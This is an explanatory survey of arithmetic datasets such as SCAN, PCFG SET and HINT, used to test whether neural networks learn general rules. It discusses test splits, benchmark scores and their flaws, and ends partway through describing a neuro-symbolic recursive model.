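# Arithmetic datasets as tests of whether machines learn general concepts

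## Why arithmetic is used to test learning

An arithmetic dataset is a collection of calculation problems paired with their answers. Machine learning researchers train a program to fit some of the problems, then test it on others it has not seen. A program can fit the training problems in many ways, only some of which amount to knowing how to add, so researchers use the test problems to check whether it has learned addition.

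A learner that has seen every sum of two two-digit numbers, from 10 + 10 to 99 + 99, may have stored all 90 × 90 = 8,100 answers in a lookup table. It may instead have learned the procedure taught in school, which is to add the digits in each column from right to left, including any carry, then write the last digit of each result and carry the rest. Both methods give correct answers to every two-digit sum, but they differ on a longer sum such as 347 + 285. The table has no entry for it, so it returns nothing, or perhaps the answer to a stored sum that looks similar. The procedure still works: 7 + 5 = 12, write 2 and carry 1; 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, write 3 and carry 1; 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, which gives 632.

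A longer sum such as 347 + 285 is also a fair test for a learner trained on two-digit sums, because the learner has already seen every column case in it. The rule for adding a single column (the local rule) covers only 200 cases, which are all the pairs of digits with and without an incoming carry. Two-digit sums include 181 of these. The other 19 occur when a carry enters a column containing a zero, which happens in the tens column of 105 + 207 but nowhere in 347 + 285.

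### What arithmetic offers a tester

Every sum has one right answer, but a question about language can have several. When Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization*, tested learners on short English–French translations, they had to accept two French versions of "you are" because both were common in the training sentences. Language also has exceptions, so a child who says "goed" has learned the English rule for the past tense but still gets the word wrong.

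*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) describes another problem with testing models on natural text. A model may fail because the text contained too little signal to teach the rule, or succeed by using memory and rules of thumb. The rules of arithmetic, unlike those of grammar, have no exceptions. The same rule gives the answer to 2 + 2 and to a sum of forty-digit numbers, and the tester knows the correct answer in advance.

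A computer can also write the problems, in any quantity. Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built a large dataset of school mathematics for *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019), and the unlimited supply was partly why they generated the questions instead of collecting them from people. Generating the questions also gave them precise control over difficulty and better guarantees that the answers were right. But a product of random numbers is zero if any one of them is zero, and a random expression often comes to zero or to something enormous. For most question types they therefore picked the answer first and worked backwards to a question.

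Researchers who write their own arithmetic training problems can set exact limits on them, and so can tell which test problems are new. In *A Minimalist Dataset for Systematic Generalization of Perception, Syntax, and Semantics*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2021) limit the training expressions of HINT, a dataset of handwritten arithmetic, to at most ten operators and to values no greater than 100, so anything beyond those limits is certainly new. Outsiders don't know which problems a commercial chatbot was trained on, so the experiments in *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) had to rely on the assumption that big numbers, decimals and long expressions were unfamiliar to the models.

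### The terms of the test

The *training data* are the problems that a learner adjusts itself to, and the *test data* are the problems used to measure it afterwards. If the tester shuffles the 8,100 two-digit sums and sets 800 aside, those 800 are *in-distribution* because they come from the same process and the same range as the rest. The sum 347 + 285 is *out-of-distribution* because it differs systematically from the training sums. Solving one of the 800 is *interpolation*, since its length and values lie within the training range, and solving 347 + 285 is *extrapolation*. Interpolation can be easy because, according to *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023), a random split leaves most held-out problems close to some training problem, and a learner can do well enough by filling the gaps between training problems.

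A problem can be interpolation and still be out-of-distribution. For example, a tester could remove from the training data every sum whose first number has a 7 in the tens place, then ask for 74 + 12. This is interpolation because the numbers are no longer or larger than those in training, but it is out-of-distribution because that combination of digit and place was removed. Solving it requires *systematic generalisation*, which means applying the rules for familiar combinations to new combinations of known parts. The learner has seen 7 elsewhere and other digits in that place, and must now handle a 7 there. Working out (3 + 4) × 2 requires the same of someone who knows 3 + 4, 7 × 2 and how to use brackets.

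Most of these datasets score by *exact match*, which counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right. For 347 + 285 = 632, the answers 631 and 17 both score zero. Long answers are harder to get entirely right. A learner that gets each digit right 98% of the time, independently of the others, will get about 94% of three-digit answers right but only 67% of twenty-digit ones.

Many datasets also provide *supervision by final answers only*. During training, the learner receives (3 + 2) × 8 and the answer 40, but not the intermediate result 5 or the rule that brackets are evaluated first.

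A *recurrent network* reads a problem one symbol at a time, updating a summary of the earlier symbols as it goes. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a common version. A *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, relates all the symbols to one another at once through a mechanism called attention, so it needs a positional encoding, which is extra information that marks each symbol's position. A *neuro-symbolic model* combines a neural network that recognises symbols with a component that reasons using explicit rules or programs.

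### An argument about minds

The worry behind these tests predates the systems being tested. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued against the view that the mind is, at the level of thought, a neural network (then called a "connectionist" system). They began by observing that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English by memorising a huge phrase book could easily know one sentence but not the other, since they could learn any part of the book without the rest.

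People who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that speakers must build sentences out of parts. If "John" and "the girl" are phrases of the same type, and either can go on either side of "loves", then anyone who has mastered the first sentence has mastered the second. They argued that thoughts show the same pattern and so must have parts too. Connectionist networks, as they understood them, have no such parts. A network can link a given input to a given output, but nothing in its design ensures that a network that can handle the first sentence can also handle the second.

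Fodor and Pylyshyn had already used arithmetic as an analogy for language. In their view, knowing a language supports an unbounded number of sentences, much as knowing addition supports an unbounded number of sums. They dismissed storing every input with its output as a trick. But they did not want their case to depend on infinity, because a critic can object that nobody has ever done infinitely many sums. Their argument from systematicity needs only the ordinary fact that related abilities occur together.

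How much a test score bears on all this is disputed. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) imagine a language with exactly four sentences, which relate *a* to *a*, *a* to *b*, *b* to *a* and *b* to *b*. A list of the four would serve a speaker perfectly and is probably the most efficient way to store so small a language, but it cannot explain why every speaker has all four. On this reading, Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave systematically, only that the network explained why the behaviour was systematic. They even allowed that networks might be the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs. A dataset measures behaviour, so a perfect score does not settle whether the network explains the pattern. A poor score is still relevant, because a learner that fails to behave systematically has no systematicity to explain.

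### SCAN, PCFG and the Mathematics dataset

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the old argument with an experiment. Their dataset, SCAN, pairs 20,910 commands in a toy English of 13 words with the actions that carry them out. For example, "jump thrice" becomes three jumps, and "jump opposite left" becomes two left turns and a jump. They trained recurrent networks of many sizes and varied the choice of test commands. When they held back a random fifth of the commands, the network that did best overall got 99.7% of them right. When they trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on those that need 24 to 48, it got 13.8%, and the highest score from any network was 20.8%. In another test, the training data contained "jump" only on its own, but included "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. The design that did best overall then got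 only 0.08% of commands such as "jump twice" right.

Even when trained on only 4% of the commands, the network got about 93% of the others right. Lake and Baroni concluded that it was recombining pieces it had seen, a real and useful ability, but had not extracted the rules. Its errors support this conclusion. In the variant where "turn left" was the isolated command, the network reached 90%, apparently because left turns also occur inside many other action sequences. Yet it could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", a gap that is hard to imagine in a person.

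Lake and Baroni recognised an objection to their "jump" test, that a network that has seen the word only in isolation has little evidence that it is the same sort of word as "walk". When they added 8 combined "jump" commands to the training data, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network improved gradually, whereas a learner that had the rule should have needed only one example. A reply, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

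Hupkes and colleagues thought that researchers were using the word "compositional" for several different abilities, so they set out to test each one separately. Their dataset, PCFG SET, is named after the probabilistic context-free grammar that generates its problems. Each problem asks for edits to a string of letters. "Repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C, and "append swap F G H , repeat I J" gives H G F I J I J. Operations can be nested, as in a bracketed sum. A transformer got 92% on ordinary test problems, 72% on problems that applied one function directly to another in pairings absent from the training data, and 50% on problems longer than any in training. An LSTM network got 79%, 53% and 30% on the same three tests. Hupkes and colleagues caution against treating such scores as a yes or no answer to whether a model is compositional. Any model that gets a new sequence right has recombined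 some parts by some rule, so researchers need to find out whether its parts and rules are the ones that produced the data.

In 2016, Sara Veldhoen and colleagues trained networks on nested arithmetic expressions spelled out in words. The Mathematics dataset of Saxton and colleagues was far larger, with two million training questions for each type of problem. The questions come mostly from a school curriculum up to age 16 and are written as plain strings of characters. The dataset tests interpolation and extrapolation separately. The interpolation tests contain new questions of the trained types, at most 2% of which repeat a training question. The extrapolation tests use larger numbers, more terms or more steps. The transformer averaged 76% on interpolation and 50% on extrapolation, while the LSTM that did best on interpolation averaged 58% and 42%. Only some problem types have an extrapolation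 version, so the two averages cover different mixtures of problems and the gap between them can't be attributed to extrapolation alone.

Results on particular kinds of problem are more informative than the averages. The transformer scored 90% or more on problems that involved only adding and subtracting, or only multiplying and dividing. It scored about 50% on problems that mixed all four operations with brackets, which required it to calculate intermediate values. Both kinds of network could add a row of up to six ones but gave 6 as the sum of seven ones, although they could add longer rows of much bigger, varied numbers. One trained transformer answered "Calculate 17 * 4." with 68, but answered 69 when the full stop was missing. Saxton and colleagues suspected that the networks were using shallow tricks instead of a procedure.

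These scores have since been surpassed. In *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020) reached 100% on SCAN, including on longer outputs, with a model in which a neural network issues instructions and a symbolic machine carries them out. One component sorts words into categories, so that "thrice" behaves like "twice". Without it, three of five training runs fell to about 20%. Those models had learned to interpret "jump around right thrice" as if "right thrice" were a unit, a mistake that did not lower their training accuracy because the pattern never occurred in training.

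The success also did not carry over to PCFG SET, where the system scored about zero when Li, Zhu and colleagues adapted it. Their own neuro-symbolic model got 100% on both datasets. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) instead prompted a language model with a handful of examples and reached 99.7% on any SCAN split, with no further training.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni themselves reported in *Nature* that a transformer trained on many small artificial languages had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the model on close variants of its task. The rules in its training languages produced between two and eight coloured discs. The model could learn a new word for repeating a disc a given number of times within that range, though less reliably towards the top, but it could not learn a word for repeating a disc once or nine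 times. When they trained a new model on rules of every length except four, it could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times.

A SCAN score also doesn't show why a network failed. A network may fail on a long command because it combines the words incorrectly or because it can't produce such a long output. Li and colleagues designed HINT to let testers examine such causes separately.

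## How a dataset separates perception, syntax and semantics

A HINT problem is an image of a handwritten expression, such as (3 + 2) × 8, together with its answer, 40. Li and colleagues first presented the dataset in *A HINT from Arithmetic* (2021), a paper they published under its present title in 2023. They wanted to test whether a machine can learn from such pairs which symbols are in the image, how the symbols combine, and what they stand for.

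### Building the problems

The handwriting comes from CROHME, a competition in recognising handwritten mathematical formulas. Li and colleagues took images of 16 symbols from it: the ten digits, the operators +, −, × and ÷, and the two brackets. In their later paper on a neuro-symbolic model, they say HINT is hard partly because real handwriting is varied and ambiguous, and partly because of the brackets and the need to apply operations to the results of other operations.

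A program generates random expressions in prefix notation, which puts each operator in front of the two things it applies to. The prefix string × + 3 2 8 can only mean "multiply the sum of 3 and 2 by 8", so it needs no brackets. The program then converts each string to the usual infix notation, with operators between the numbers, and adds brackets only where the order of operations requires them. So × + 3 2 8 becomes (3 + 2) × 8, while + 3 × 2 8 becomes 3 + 2 × 8. Every number in an expression has a single digit.

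Next, a solver works out the answer. Addition and multiplication have their usual meanings, but subtraction stops at zero, so a − b comes to max(0, a − b). Division rounds up to a whole number, so a ÷ b comes to ⌈a/b⌉. Three examples show the rules at work:

- (3 + 2) × 8 = 5 × 8 = 40.
- 5 − 3 − 5 × 2 = 0. The multiplication comes first and gives 10. Then 5 − 3 = 2, and 2 − 10 would be −8, which the rule replaces with 0.
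- 2 ÷ (5 × 4) = 1. The bracket gives 20, and 2/20 is 0.1, which rounds up to 1.

These rules keep every value a non-negative whole number, so the learner can always write its answer as a string of digits, one at a time. But they also make HINT's arithmetic differ from school arithmetic. In HINT, 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5, because the subtraction stops at zero before the addition, and 7 ÷ 2 × 2 equals 8. The learner has to work out these rules from the examples.

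Finally, the program picks a random image for each symbol in the expression and joins the images in a row. The learner receives only the row and the final answer, not a list of the symbols.

### Three levels of meaning

Li and colleagues distinguish three levels: perception, syntax and semantics. *Perception* turns pixels into symbols. *Syntax* is how symbols combine into a valid expression, which a grammar can describe and a tree diagram can show. *Semantics* is what the symbols mean, such as the value "5" stands for or the result of applying "+" to 1 and 1.

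For (3 + 2) × 8, perception turns seven small images into an opening bracket, a 3, a plus sign and so on. Syntax puts the multiplication at the top of the tree, with the bracketed sum as one of its two branches. Semantics supplies the values of the digits and the meanings of + and ×, so the sum is 5 and the whole expression is 40.

A learner solving (3 + 2) × 8 can go wrong in perception, syntax or semantics. If it misreads the 3 as an 8, it gets 80. If it reads the symbols correctly but ignores the brackets, it gets 19. If it groups the symbols correctly but takes × to mean addition, it gets 13. A tester who sees only a wrong answer usually can't tell which mistake produced it, since many mistakes can lead to the same number. HINT's test data therefore vary the demands on each level across whole groups of problems.

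The levels are kinds of meaning and are not ordered by difficulty. Most adults would find 9 × 9 × 2 easier than an expression with ten operators and many brackets. In HINT, however, 9 × 9 × 2 requires extrapolation in semantics, because its result, 162, is larger than any value in training, while the longer expression may require only interpolation.

### The five test sets

For an expression *x*, let *n*(*x*) be its number of operators and *m*(*x*) the largest value that occurs anywhere in its calculation, including intermediate values and the final answer. The training data is limited to expressions with *n*(*x*) ≤ 10 and *m*(*x*) ≤ 100. The table defines the five test sets in the same terms. Its examples are invented, and the first two assume that (3 + 2) × 8 was in the training data and that 7 × 8 − (6 + 4) ÷ 5 was not.

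| Test set | Definition | Example | Generalisation needed beyond new handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | *x* is a training expression | (3 + 2) × 8 = 40 | None |
| SS | *x* is not a training expression; *n*(*x*) ≤ 10, *m*(*x*) ≤ 100 | 7 × 8 − (6 + 4) ÷ 5 = 54 | Interpolation in syntax and semantics |
| LS | *n*(*x*) > 10, *m*(*x*) ≤ 100 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 24 | Extrapolation in syntax, interpolation in semantics |
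| SL | *n*(*x*) ≤ 10, *m*(*x*) > 100 | 9 × 9 × 2 ÷ 9 = 18 | Interpolation in syntax, extrapolation in semantics |
| LL | *n*(*x*) > 10, *m*(*x*) > 100 | 9 × 9 × 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 171 | Extrapolation in syntax and semantics |

In the two-letter names, the first letter gives the length of the expression (short or long) and the second gives the size of its values (small or large). All five sets use images that never appeared in training, so every test problem partly tests perception. Li and colleagues summarize the scheme on the paper's poster as three shifts: from seen to unseen images, from short to long expressions, and from small to large values.

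The sets are most useful when compared. A learner that had memorized the answer to every training expression could do well on I if it could read the new handwriting, but it would fail on SS, where the expressions are new. SS, LS, SL and LL form a two-by-two design, so a tester can lengthen the expressions while keeping the values small, or raise the values while keeping the expressions short. If a learner does well on SS and SL but badly on LS, the length of the expressions is probably the cause.

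### What the five sets still mix together

The design only partly separates the three levels. The points below are inferences from the definitions, not findings of the paper, although its appendix is relevant to two of them.

A longer expression places more demands on perception and memory as well as syntax. An LS problem has at least 11 operators and 12 digits, so the learner must read at least 23 symbols. If it reads each one correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will read all 23 correctly only 79% of the time. For a problem with three operators and no brackets, the figure is 93%. The learner must also carry out more operations and keep track of more of the expression. A learner that has the grammar right could therefore still get a low LS score because it reads poorly or has a weak memory. Li and colleagues can rule out poor reading, because they also ran their tests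 with symbols instead of images as input.

Counting operators is also a rough way to measure syntax, because a shorter expression can have a more complicated structure. The LS example in the table is a row of additions, which anyone can solve by keeping a running total. The expression 8 − (7 − (6 − (5 − (4 − (3 − 2))))) has only six operators and belongs in SS if it was not a training expression, but someone solving it has to remember the numbers from 8 down to 4 until they have worked out the innermost bracket.

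The semantic comparison between SS and SL is flawed in a different way, because every SL problem contains a multiplication, while many SS problems may not. Ten operators join eleven numbers, and eleven nines add up to only 99. Subtraction and division never make a value larger in HINT, so an expression with at most ten operators can't pass 100 without a multiplication. The appendix of *A HINT from Arithmetic* confirms that multiplication is more common in SL. A learner that is bad at multiplying will therefore score worse on SL than on SS, even if large values are no harder for it. A fairer comparison would match the SL problems with SS problems that contain as many multiplications.

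SL problems also vary in how much the large value matters. The definition requires only that some value exceed 100, even an intermediate one. In 9 × 9 × 2 ÷ 9, the values are 81, 162 and 18, so the learner has to handle 162 but never has to write it. Just over a quarter of the problems in SL and LL combined have an answer of 100 or less. According to the appendix, these two sets make up 40% of the test problems, and 29% of all test answers exceed 100. Answers that large can occur only in these sets.

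The remaining problems in SL and LL also test whether a learner can write longer answers. It has to produce numbers such as 162 or 171, and sometimes longer ones, although the only three-digit answer it can meet in training is 100. *A HINT from Arithmetic* criticises SCAN, a dataset of toy English commands, for mixing syntax with output length. LS avoids that problem because its answers never exceed 100, however long the expressions are. SL, however, mixes output length with semantics. A tester could distinguish the two by scoring SL problems with small and large answers separately.

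Subtraction that stops at zero creates another gap. The problem 5 − 9 × 9 × 2 belongs in SL because 162 occurs in its calculation, but a learner that computed 9 × 9 × 2 as 20 or 2,000 would still get the correct answer, 0. Rounding up in division has a similar effect. In 9 × 9 × 2 ÷ 9, any product from 154 to 162 gives 18.

A learner can answer two of the three examples given earlier correctly while misunderstanding an operation. Suppose it groups the symbols correctly but treats × as addition. It will work out 5 − 3 − 5 × 2 as 2 − 7, which comes to 0, and 2 ÷ (5 × 4) as 2 ÷ 9, which comes to 1. Both answers are right, so only (3 + 2) × 8 exposes the mistake. A tester could measure how often this happens across the dataset by putting a wrong value or a wrong operation into the solver and counting the answers that stay the same.

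### Learning a new symbol

The five main test sets use symbols that the model saw throughout training. Li and colleagues added a separate split to test whether a trained model can learn a new symbol quickly and then use it in more complex expressions. The model trains first on the main training data, then on a much smaller set of examples containing the new symbol.

Each of the six new concepts is represented by a handwritten letter. Two are numbers, *x* for 11 and *y* for 12, and the other four are operators. Operators *a* and *b* have the same precedence as + and −; *a* gives the larger of two numbers and *b* the smaller. Operators *c* and *d* have the same precedence as × and ÷, and give the arithmetic mean and the harmonic mean.

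Each new symbol tests all three levels of meaning. To use *a*, for example, a learner has to recognise the letter, place it correctly in the order of operations, and discover that it picks the larger number. The expression 7 *a* 2 × 3 tests the last two together. Because *a* has the same precedence as addition, the multiplication comes first, and the larger of 7 and 6 is 7. A learner that applied *a* first would get 7 × 3 = 21. The new numbers are less demanding syntactically, because *x* can go wherever a digit can, but they are the first single written symbols with values above 9.

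The split resembles Lake and Baroni's "jump" test, except that their training data contained the new word only on its own. In HINT, the few examples use the new symbol inside expressions, so the learner has some evidence of what kind of symbol it is.

### Two earlier datasets with handwritten input

Earlier arithmetic datasets than HINT also used handwriting and gave only final answers. The best known, MNIST-Add, uses images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In *DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) trained a system on pairs of these images labelled only with the sum of the two digits. For example, an image of a 3 and an image of a 5 are labelled 8, and the system is not given the individual digits.

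In DeepProbLog, a neural network looks at each image and gives a probability for each of the ten digits. A logic program then combines the probabilities. If the label is 3, the digits could be 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0, as *EXPLAIN, AGREE, LEARN* (2024) sets out in a later use of the same task. Writing *p*(*i*) for the probability that the first image shows digit *i*, and *q*(*j*) for the probability that the second shows *j*, the probability of the right sum is

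*p*(0)*q*(3) + *p*(1)*q*(2) + *p*(2)*q*(1) + *p*(3)*q*(0).

Training adjusts the network to raise this total. From many pairs with different sums, the network learns to tell the digits apart, although some systems can reach correct sums while misidentifying the digits.

Manhaeve and colleagues wrote the rule of addition into the program, so the network only had to learn to recognise digits. They compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary image network that had no such rule and had to sort each pair of images into one of the 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18. DeepProbLog learned faster and reached higher accuracy. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), a longer account of the system, attributes the gap to the ordinary network having to learn 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's network had to learn only ten digits.

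Because the rule is built in, success on longer sums also doesn't show that the network has learned to generalise to greater lengths. Manhaeve and colleagues point out that their system can go on to multi-digit numbers without further training, but people wrote the part that handles the extra length. *DeepProofLog* (2025) generates its MNIST-Add data in the same way, and its logic program includes the rule for adding a column of digits, so the network doesn't have to learn it.

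Accuracy on MNIST-Add can still fall as the numbers get longer. *EXPLAIN, AGREE, LEARN* compares systems on numbers of up to 15 digits and includes, for reference, the score expected from a digit recogniser that is 99% accurate. Such a recogniser would read all 30 digits in two 15-digit numbers correctly about 74% of the time, against 96% for two two-digit numbers. Because the addition rule is built in, that fall comes entirely from perception, whereas a similar fall on HINT could have several causes.

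The second predecessor, HWF (Hand-Written Formula), came from the group that later built HINT. In *Closed Loop Neural-Symbolic Learning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2020) used digits and the four operators from CROHME, but no brackets, to generate 10,000 training formulas and 2,000 test formulas, all with single-digit numbers. As in HINT, the learner was given the image and the final result, but not the formula itself.

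HWF adds operators and their order to the task of reading digits, but its designers built most of this knowledge into their models. They cut each image into single symbols in advance. They also supplied a grammar, which ruled out invalid formulas, and a calculator, which applied the correct operations. The neural network had to learn only which symbol each small image showed.

HWF tests perception more directly than HINT does. It has two scores, the share of formulas with the correct result and the share of symbols that the network identified correctly. The second score lets a tester catch a misread formula that happens to give the right result. A HINT learner returns only a number, so the tester has to infer from its answers how well it reads the symbols.

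HWF's two scores also show that a small rate of errors in reading symbols can cause many wrong results. One model, trained on all the data after some initial training on labelled symbols, identified 96.4% of symbols but got only 68.5% of results right. The best model identified 99.7% of symbols and got 98.5% of results right. The calculator made no mistakes in either case, so the difference came from perception alone.

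The three datasets differ largely in what their designers told the learner. In the MNIST-Add experiment, DeepProbLog was given the rules of addition, while the ordinary network had to learn to add from the same images and sums. Similarly, if a researcher connected a network to HINT's own solver, the SL problems would test little more than handwriting recognition. Two HINT scores are therefore comparable only if both learners had to discover the same rules.

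## What learners scored at each level

Li and colleagues first tested networks with no built-in rules of arithmetic on HINT. An image recogniser scanned the handwritten row one window at a time, and a recurrent network or a transformer turned the result into an answer, last digit first. Both parts started from random settings and trained on 998,000 problems. The 46,620 test problems had up to 20 operators and values up to 10,000. Li and colleagues then repeated the tests with the symbols themselves as input instead of handwriting.

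The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right. Each figure for the trained networks is the median of five runs. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a recurrent network somewhat simpler than the LSTM. The best transformer applies the same layer repeatedly and tracks the distances between symbols instead of their absolute positions.

| Learner | Input | I | SS | LS | SL | LL | All |
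|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Images | 66.7 | 58.7 | 33.1 | 9.4 | 12.8 | 35.9 |
| LSTM | Images | 83.9 | 79.7 | 62.0 | 11.2 | 21.0 | 51.5 |
| Original transformer | Images | 20.9 | 9.3 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Best transformer | Images | 88.4 | 86.0 | 62.5 | 10.9 | 19.0 | 53.1 |
| GRU | Symbols | 76.2 | 69.5 | 42.8 | 10.5 | 15.1 | 42.5 |
| LSTM | Symbols | 92.9 | 90.9 | 74.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 | 58.9 |
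| Original transformer | Symbols | 93.9 | 91.0 | 33.2 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 47.4 |
| Best transformer | Symbols | 98.0 | 96.8 | 78.2 | 11.7 | 22.4 | 61.5 |
| GPT-3, answering directly | Symbols | 19.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| GPT-3, working in steps | Symbols | 42.0 | 36.0 | 5.0 | 49.0 | 6.0 | 27.6 |

### Longer expressions and larger values

With symbols as input, set I contains no new problems, so the best transformer's 98.0% measures how well it fitted problems it had already seen. It scored only 1.2 points lower on the new expressions in SS, so it can't have been relying on stored answers.

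Its score fell far more on the longer expressions in LS. Li and colleagues attribute this to the brackets. A bracket can enclose an expression of any length, so two symbols that belong together may be far apart, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers to connect them. Positional encoding also matters, since changing it alone raised the original transformer's score on LS from 33.2% to 72.1%.

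Li and colleagues also point out that the same kind of transformer had scored perfectly on longer SCAN commands in earlier work. That comparison depends on where the tester draws the line between short and long commands. Their later paper lists a score of only 20%, from the same earlier work, for transformers on SCAN's usual length test.

Every network was almost always wrong on SL and LL problems with answers over 100. The scores on these sets are above zero because about 5,100 of the 18,640 problems have an answer of 100 or less and are included only because an intermediate value is large. The best transformer got about 3,250 of the 18,640 right with symbols. If nearly all of those had small answers, it solved almost two-thirds of the problems whose answers were no larger than the numbers in training.

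This probably also explains why the transformer did better on LL than on SL, even though LL problems are longer. A longer expression has more steps where subtraction or division can bring a large value back down, so more LL problems probably end in a small answer.

The overall average doesn't show these differences. A learner that got every problem in I, SS and LS right and every other problem wrong would average 60%, close to the best transformer's 61.5%. The average therefore depends heavily on how many problems the designers put in each set.

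### What the handwriting costs

The image and symbol tests use the same expressions and network design, so the gap in scores between them comes from having to learn to recognize symbols in images. For the best transformer, the gap was 9.6 points on I, 10.8 on SS and 15.7 on LS. The wider gap on LS makes sense, since longer expressions contain more symbols to misread. On SL the gap was only 0.8 points, but the network failed most of those problems even when given symbols, so its score had little room to fall.

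The gap between symbol and image scores includes more than misread symbols. The original transformer scored 93.9% on I with symbols and 20.9% with images. Other networks with the same image recogniser scored over 80% on the same images, so the handwriting was evidently legible. The original transformer failed to learn to read and calculate at the same time from final answers alone.

The best transformer learned to tell the symbols apart without labels for individual symbols. When Li and colleagues plotted its internal representations of the test images, each symbol formed its own cluster, and digits, operators and brackets mostly occupied different regions.

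### GPT-3 on HINT

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, without training it on HINT. They gave it 100 problems from each set, written as symbols. GPT-3 averaged 8.6% when asked for the answer directly, and 27.6% when prompted to think step by step and write out a chain of thought first. Language models have since become much better at arithmetic, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

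GPT-3's pattern of errors was nearly the reverse of the trained networks'. With a chain of thought, it got 49% on SL, about four times the score of any trained network, but only 5% on LS, where the expressions are long. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's training data included larger numbers, and that writing out the steps helped it use them.

The comparison is unfair to GPT-3 in one respect. Its prompt contained only a request for the expression's value, without HINT's special rules for subtraction and division. The trained networks could learn these rules from almost a million examples.

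### New symbols

After the main training, Li and colleagues tested whether the networks could learn new symbols from 1,000 or 1,100 examples of each, mixed with old examples to prevent forgetting. They concede that a person would need fewer. The best transformer averaged 52.8% on expressions containing *x*, which stands for 11, close to its 53.1% on the main test. It averaged 46.4% on the operator that picks the larger of two numbers, but only 27.3% on the arithmetic mean and 30.4% on the harmonic mean.

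Even on set I, where the expressions came from the training examples, the transformer scored about 60% on the two means, against 89.2% for *x*. It had not fully learned the examples, so its low scores on harder sets can't be due only to a failure to generalise.

A stricter version of the experiment limited the length of the training examples. The transformer got 26.5% of the test expressions right when the new numbers appeared in training only on their own, without operators. It got 24.1% right when the new operators appeared only in expressions with at most two operators, the fewest that can show an operator's place in the order of operations. Some of these correct answers probably didn't require learning the new symbol, since *x* × 0 is 0 whatever *x* means.

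Li and colleagues conclude that the transformer is far from "human-level generalization", but they did not test any people, so HINT has no human score to compare with a machine's. They take their standard from Fodor's thought experiment, in which someone who understands "1", "1 + 1" and "*x*" should also understand "1 + *x*". That is plausible for a short sum, but it doesn't show how many people would correctly work out a handwritten expression with 20 operators, using a kind of division they had to infer from examples.

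### The scaling forecast

Li and colleagues tested whether larger networks and more data, which have reliably improved language models, would also solve HINT. They trained the best transformer in several sizes and on different amounts of data, and plotted its accuracy on LL with symbols as input. Assuming a log-linear trend, in which each tenfold increase in network size or data adds the same number of percentage points, they estimated that reaching 90% would take a network with 10³³ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 10¹⁵ examples. GPT-3 has about 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters, and HINT has about 10⁶ training examples.

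The forecast extends the line to networks more than 20 orders of magnitude larger than any in the paper, all of which could train on a single graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. Accuracy also can't follow such a line forever, because it can't exceed 100%.

The trend also probably measures the wrong thing. The networks got almost nothing right when the answer was over 100, so their gains on LL must have come almost entirely from problems with small answers. Those gains would stop once the network had solved all such problems, well short of 90%. To improve further, the network would have to produce large answers, and more examples from the same training range would never include one.

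The plot supports the narrower conclusion that adding more of the same data and enlarging the same transformer help very little. It doesn't rule out that a different design would do better, and Li and colleagues soon built one that reached 77.6% on LL after less than a day of training on one graphics card.

### The Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine

Li and colleagues' Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine turns an expression into a tree and computes the value at each branch, using three jointly trained parts.

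The *perception* part is an image network that assigns each piece of handwriting to one of a set of numbered symbols. At the start, the network has already sorted handwritten images by appearance, without labels, but the symbols' numbers have no meaning, and no shape is linked to a value such as three.

The *parser* arranges the symbols into a tree. It reads them from left to right, and at each step it either brings in the next symbol or attaches either of the two most recent loose symbols beneath the other. For 3 + 4 × 2, it brings in 3 and + and attaches the 3 beneath the +. It then brings in 4 and ×, attaches the 4 beneath the ×, brings in the 2 and attaches that beneath the × too. Finally it attaches the × beneath the +, so the multiplication happens first. If it had attached the 4 to the + before bringing in the ×, the tree would have meant (3 + 4) × 2. A small neural network chooses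 the moves, so the parser has to learn the order of operations.

The third part, *program induction*, searches for a short program to serve as the meaning of each symbol. Its building blocks include zero, adding one, subtracting one, checking whether two values are equal, and "if". It can also use recursion, which lets a program call itself. The programs it found for HINT include these:

- The digit 2 means "add one to zero, then add one again".
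- *x* + *y* means "if *y* is zero, the answer is *x*; otherwise add one to *x*, subtract one from *y*, and add the results".
- *x* ÷ *y* means "if *x* is zero, the answer is zero; otherwise subtract *y* from *x*, divide what is left by *y*, and add one".

The division program reproduces HINT's unusual rule of rounding quotients up. For 7 ÷ 2, it subtracts 2 repeatedly, going from 7 to 5, 3, 1 and then 0, because subtraction stops at zero. That takes four steps, so the answer is 4.

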